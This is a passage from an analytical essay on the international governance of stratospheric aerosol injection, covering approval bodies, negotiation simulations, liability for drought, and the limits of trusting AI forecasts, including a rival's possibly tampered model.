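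No existing body is well suited to approving these interventions. The UN climate convention is the closest, but the researcher Jesse Reynolds told Dialogue Earth that discussing stratospheric aerosol injection there could disrupt negotiations on cutting emissions. The physicist Paulo Artaxo objects to the Security Council because nuclear powers dominate it. He wants the UN General Assembly to create a representative body that could authorise particular experiments and perhaps consider deployment later. Reynolds doubts that the United States, China or India would join a body that could forbid what they wanted to do, and prefers a looser forum for sharing information and coordinating policy. His model would probably attract more members, but it would leave the power to approve interventions with the strongest states.

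### Rehearsing the negotiation

Researchers working with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, ran three two-day crisis simulations to see how governments might negotiate over SAI. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led the exercises, in which 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society played governments and other parties. Each role had its own aims and red lines, and the simulated conditions resembled today's international tensions.

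None of the three groups agreed on a framework. According to ARIA, which funded the work, strategic competition and national sovereignty drove the talks more than the climate did. The players representing governments exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. They often overlooked the scientists in the room, particularly early on. Misinformation also made consensus harder to reach.

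Countries that could not produce, interpret and verify evidence were unable to take part on equal terms. In the hypothetical vote above, every country knew its own gain or loss, but a government without climate modellers would have to get that estimate from someone else, perhaps from the country proposing the plan. It might then vote for a plan that would ruin its own farmers.

Role-playing by 35 people is weak evidence of what real governments would do. The organisers also designed the exercises to study negotiations in difficult conditions, as the title of a related conference session, BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), suggests, so the lack of agreement was not very surprising. The way the talks failed is more informative, and it resembles the real disputes at the UN Environment Assembly. ARIA suggests starting with shared research principles, better monitoring and investment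 in scientific capability. These are sensible suggestions, but ARIA funds research, so it could be expected to recommend more of it.

Some of that investment has begun. Jinnah and Dove report that the Degrees Initiative, which funds solar geoengineering research in developing countries, has supported more than 170 researchers in 22 of those countries. These researchers' findings could help governments check a forecast without relying on the country that made it.

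### An accusation that nobody can check

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) says it drew on interviews and workshops with more than 250 people and a separate analysis by 22 experts. The think tank also wrote four scenarios set in 2036. In one, an international agreement on restraint comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test, and in a third, misinformation threatens a research programme in the Arctic. The fourth begins when a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and no one can establish whether the accusation is true.

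Preparations for a large fleet would be hard to hide, but a small programme using modified aircraft could look much like ordinary research. Traceable particles would not help until someone released them. Inspectors might find an aircraft with tanks and nozzles and still not know what its owners intended. An accused country that refused an inspection might be hiding a cooling programme or protecting an unrelated military secret.

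An AI system could make the dispute worse. The accuser might publish an AI analysis of satellite images and shipping records that put the chance of a secret programme at 85%. The accused could publish its own analysis with a figure of 10%. Other governments could not judge between the two without the underlying records, which both countries might withhold to protect their intelligence sources.

The Centre for Future Generations concludes that independent monitoring is useful whatever a country thinks of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), because supporters need to show they are keeping to an agreement and opponents need to catch violations. The monitoring body would have to exist before anyone is accused of a violation. If it were set up during a crisis, it would have no record of normal activity for comparison, and each side would suspect the other of choosing its staff.

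### Whether accuracy could confer authority

If an AI system were far better than any government at predicting the effects of SAI, one could argue that governments ought to obey it. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who was not writing about AI. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. For example, passengers in a storm do well to follow the pilot's instructions because they all want to land safely and the pilot knows how.

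That argument works best when people share a goal. When they don't, more accurate information can settle an argument about facts while making their conflict of interests clearer. In the vote among ten countries, the six hot ones want fewer heatwaves and the monsoon country wants its rain. A perfect forecast would confirm that the monsoon country would lose 10, which would give its government a better reason to refuse.

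The philosopher David Estlund argues that someone may know the right answer and still have no right to impose it, especially when others can reasonably reject the claim that this person is the expert. Governments could reasonably reject that claim about an AI system, because nobody could check its record on century-long monsoon forecasts before the decision. If they obeyed it, they would be relying on accuracy they could not confirm.

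Governments should still give weight to an AI system's accuracy. A minister who ignored a warning from a system with a good record on similar questions would owe the public an explanation. Governments could also give a system limited powers, such as adjusting injections each month within an agreed range, just as airlines let an autopilot fly a route that people have chosen. The system's skill would be a reason to give it that job, but its authority would come from the governments, which could withdraw it.

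### Who answers for the harm

An AI system cannot pay compensation or lose an election. If the rains failed after governments followed its advice, farmers could be left with no one to compensate them. The developer could truthfully say that the forecast came with warnings, the operator that it had followed approved instructions, and the ministers that they had relied on the best available system.

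International law partly settles who may approve an intervention. States have a duty to prevent significant harm to other countries' environments, and they would still have it if they used an AI adviser. Alemanno and Sugiyama summarise work by Sulyok on how this duty might apply to cross-border harm from SAI, to cross-border harm from research, and to harm from warming that continues because SAI is not used. The duty is clearest for known risks, so if an AI system had warned of a drought, it could be harder for a government to claim later that the drought was unforeseeable. Records of what the system reported would be important evidence.

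Proving what caused a drought would be much harder. Suppose the rains in a region naturally fail one year in ten, and SAI doubles this to one year in five. The programme would then be responsible for half of the failures, but no one could tell which ones. Even two or more failures in a decade would prove little, because that would happen in about 26% of decades without SAI. A court that demanded proof for each drought might never award compensation.

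Governments could avoid this by setting up a fund that pays out whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, whatever the cause, but the fund would then pay for natural droughts too. If the monsoon country's loss of 10 came from a doubling of failed years, covering every failed year would cost about 20, the eight winners' entire gain from the plan. Paying half of each loss would be right on average, but that fraction depends on a climate model's estimate of how much SAI had increased the risk, and the two sides would probably dispute the estimate.

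Artaxo asked who would pay if stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) disrupted India's rainfall, and a plan is not ready for a vote until it answers that question. The governments that approve the plan should be responsible for paying victims, so that a farmer would not have to sue an AI company in another country. They would need to agree on the compensation formula and put in the money before the first flight. After paying victims, they could try to recover the cost from a negligent operator or developer.

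### Who controls the model and its objective

Like the experts in the ten-country example, an AI system would recommend or reject the plan depending on its instructions. Whoever writes those instructions therefore has a large influence on the decision, even if elected governments cast the final votes.

Governments should agree publicly on the objective before the system starts searching for a plan. Otherwise, a country could privately try several objectives and propose the one whose plan suited it best. Governments could also require the proposer to produce a plan for each of several objectives. The monsoon country might then find that a different injection pattern would cut its loss from 10 to 2 with little harm to the others.

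The developer of an AI model can change its behaviour with an update, so approval should apply to a particular version and lapse if anyone alters it. The developer's home government might also have the legal power to order a change or cut off foreign users. Outside examiners can look for hidden changes, but only if the developer or its government gives them access. States that shared responsibility for a programme would have good reason to insist on their own copies of the model and of the data and settings needed to run it.

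### Evidence from a rival's AI

Governments would have good reason to distrust a favourable forecast from a rival's AI system, even if it were accurate. Suppose a government thinks a plan is equally likely to be safe or harmful for its farmers, and that an unaltered AI system would classify the plan correctly 90% of the time. If an unaltered system rated the plan safe, the government could be 90% confident that it was. But if there were an even chance that the rival had altered the system to rate the plan safe regardless, the government could be only about 63% confident in the same rating.

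The risk of tampering would not make an unfavourable verdict less reliable. A system that the rival had adjusted would never criticise the plan, so any criticism must have come from one it had not adjusted, and the government could be 90% confident that the plan was harmful. Governments should therefore take a rival's AI more seriously when it reports problems with the rival's own plan than when it endorses the plan.

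Other evidence can be convincing no matter who produced it. A state could check a mathematical proof on its own computers, measure the forcing with its own instruments, or rerun a sample of simulations in its own climate model. It couldn't check a forecast of the monsoon in 2070 in any of these ways, so even governments negotiating honestly would probably continue to dispute it.

AI could also reduce the inequality that the simulations exposed. A small country that cannot afford a team of climate modellers might use an AI system to read a plan, find weak assumptions and prepare questions for the negotiation. This would help more with interpreting evidence than with producing it, because many developing countries lack basic atmospheric measurements from before any intervention. If they also had to rely on the proposer's AI to interpret the evidence, they would be no more independent than before.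 They would need a choice of AI systems and their own instruments, installed several years before the first flight to record their normal weather.
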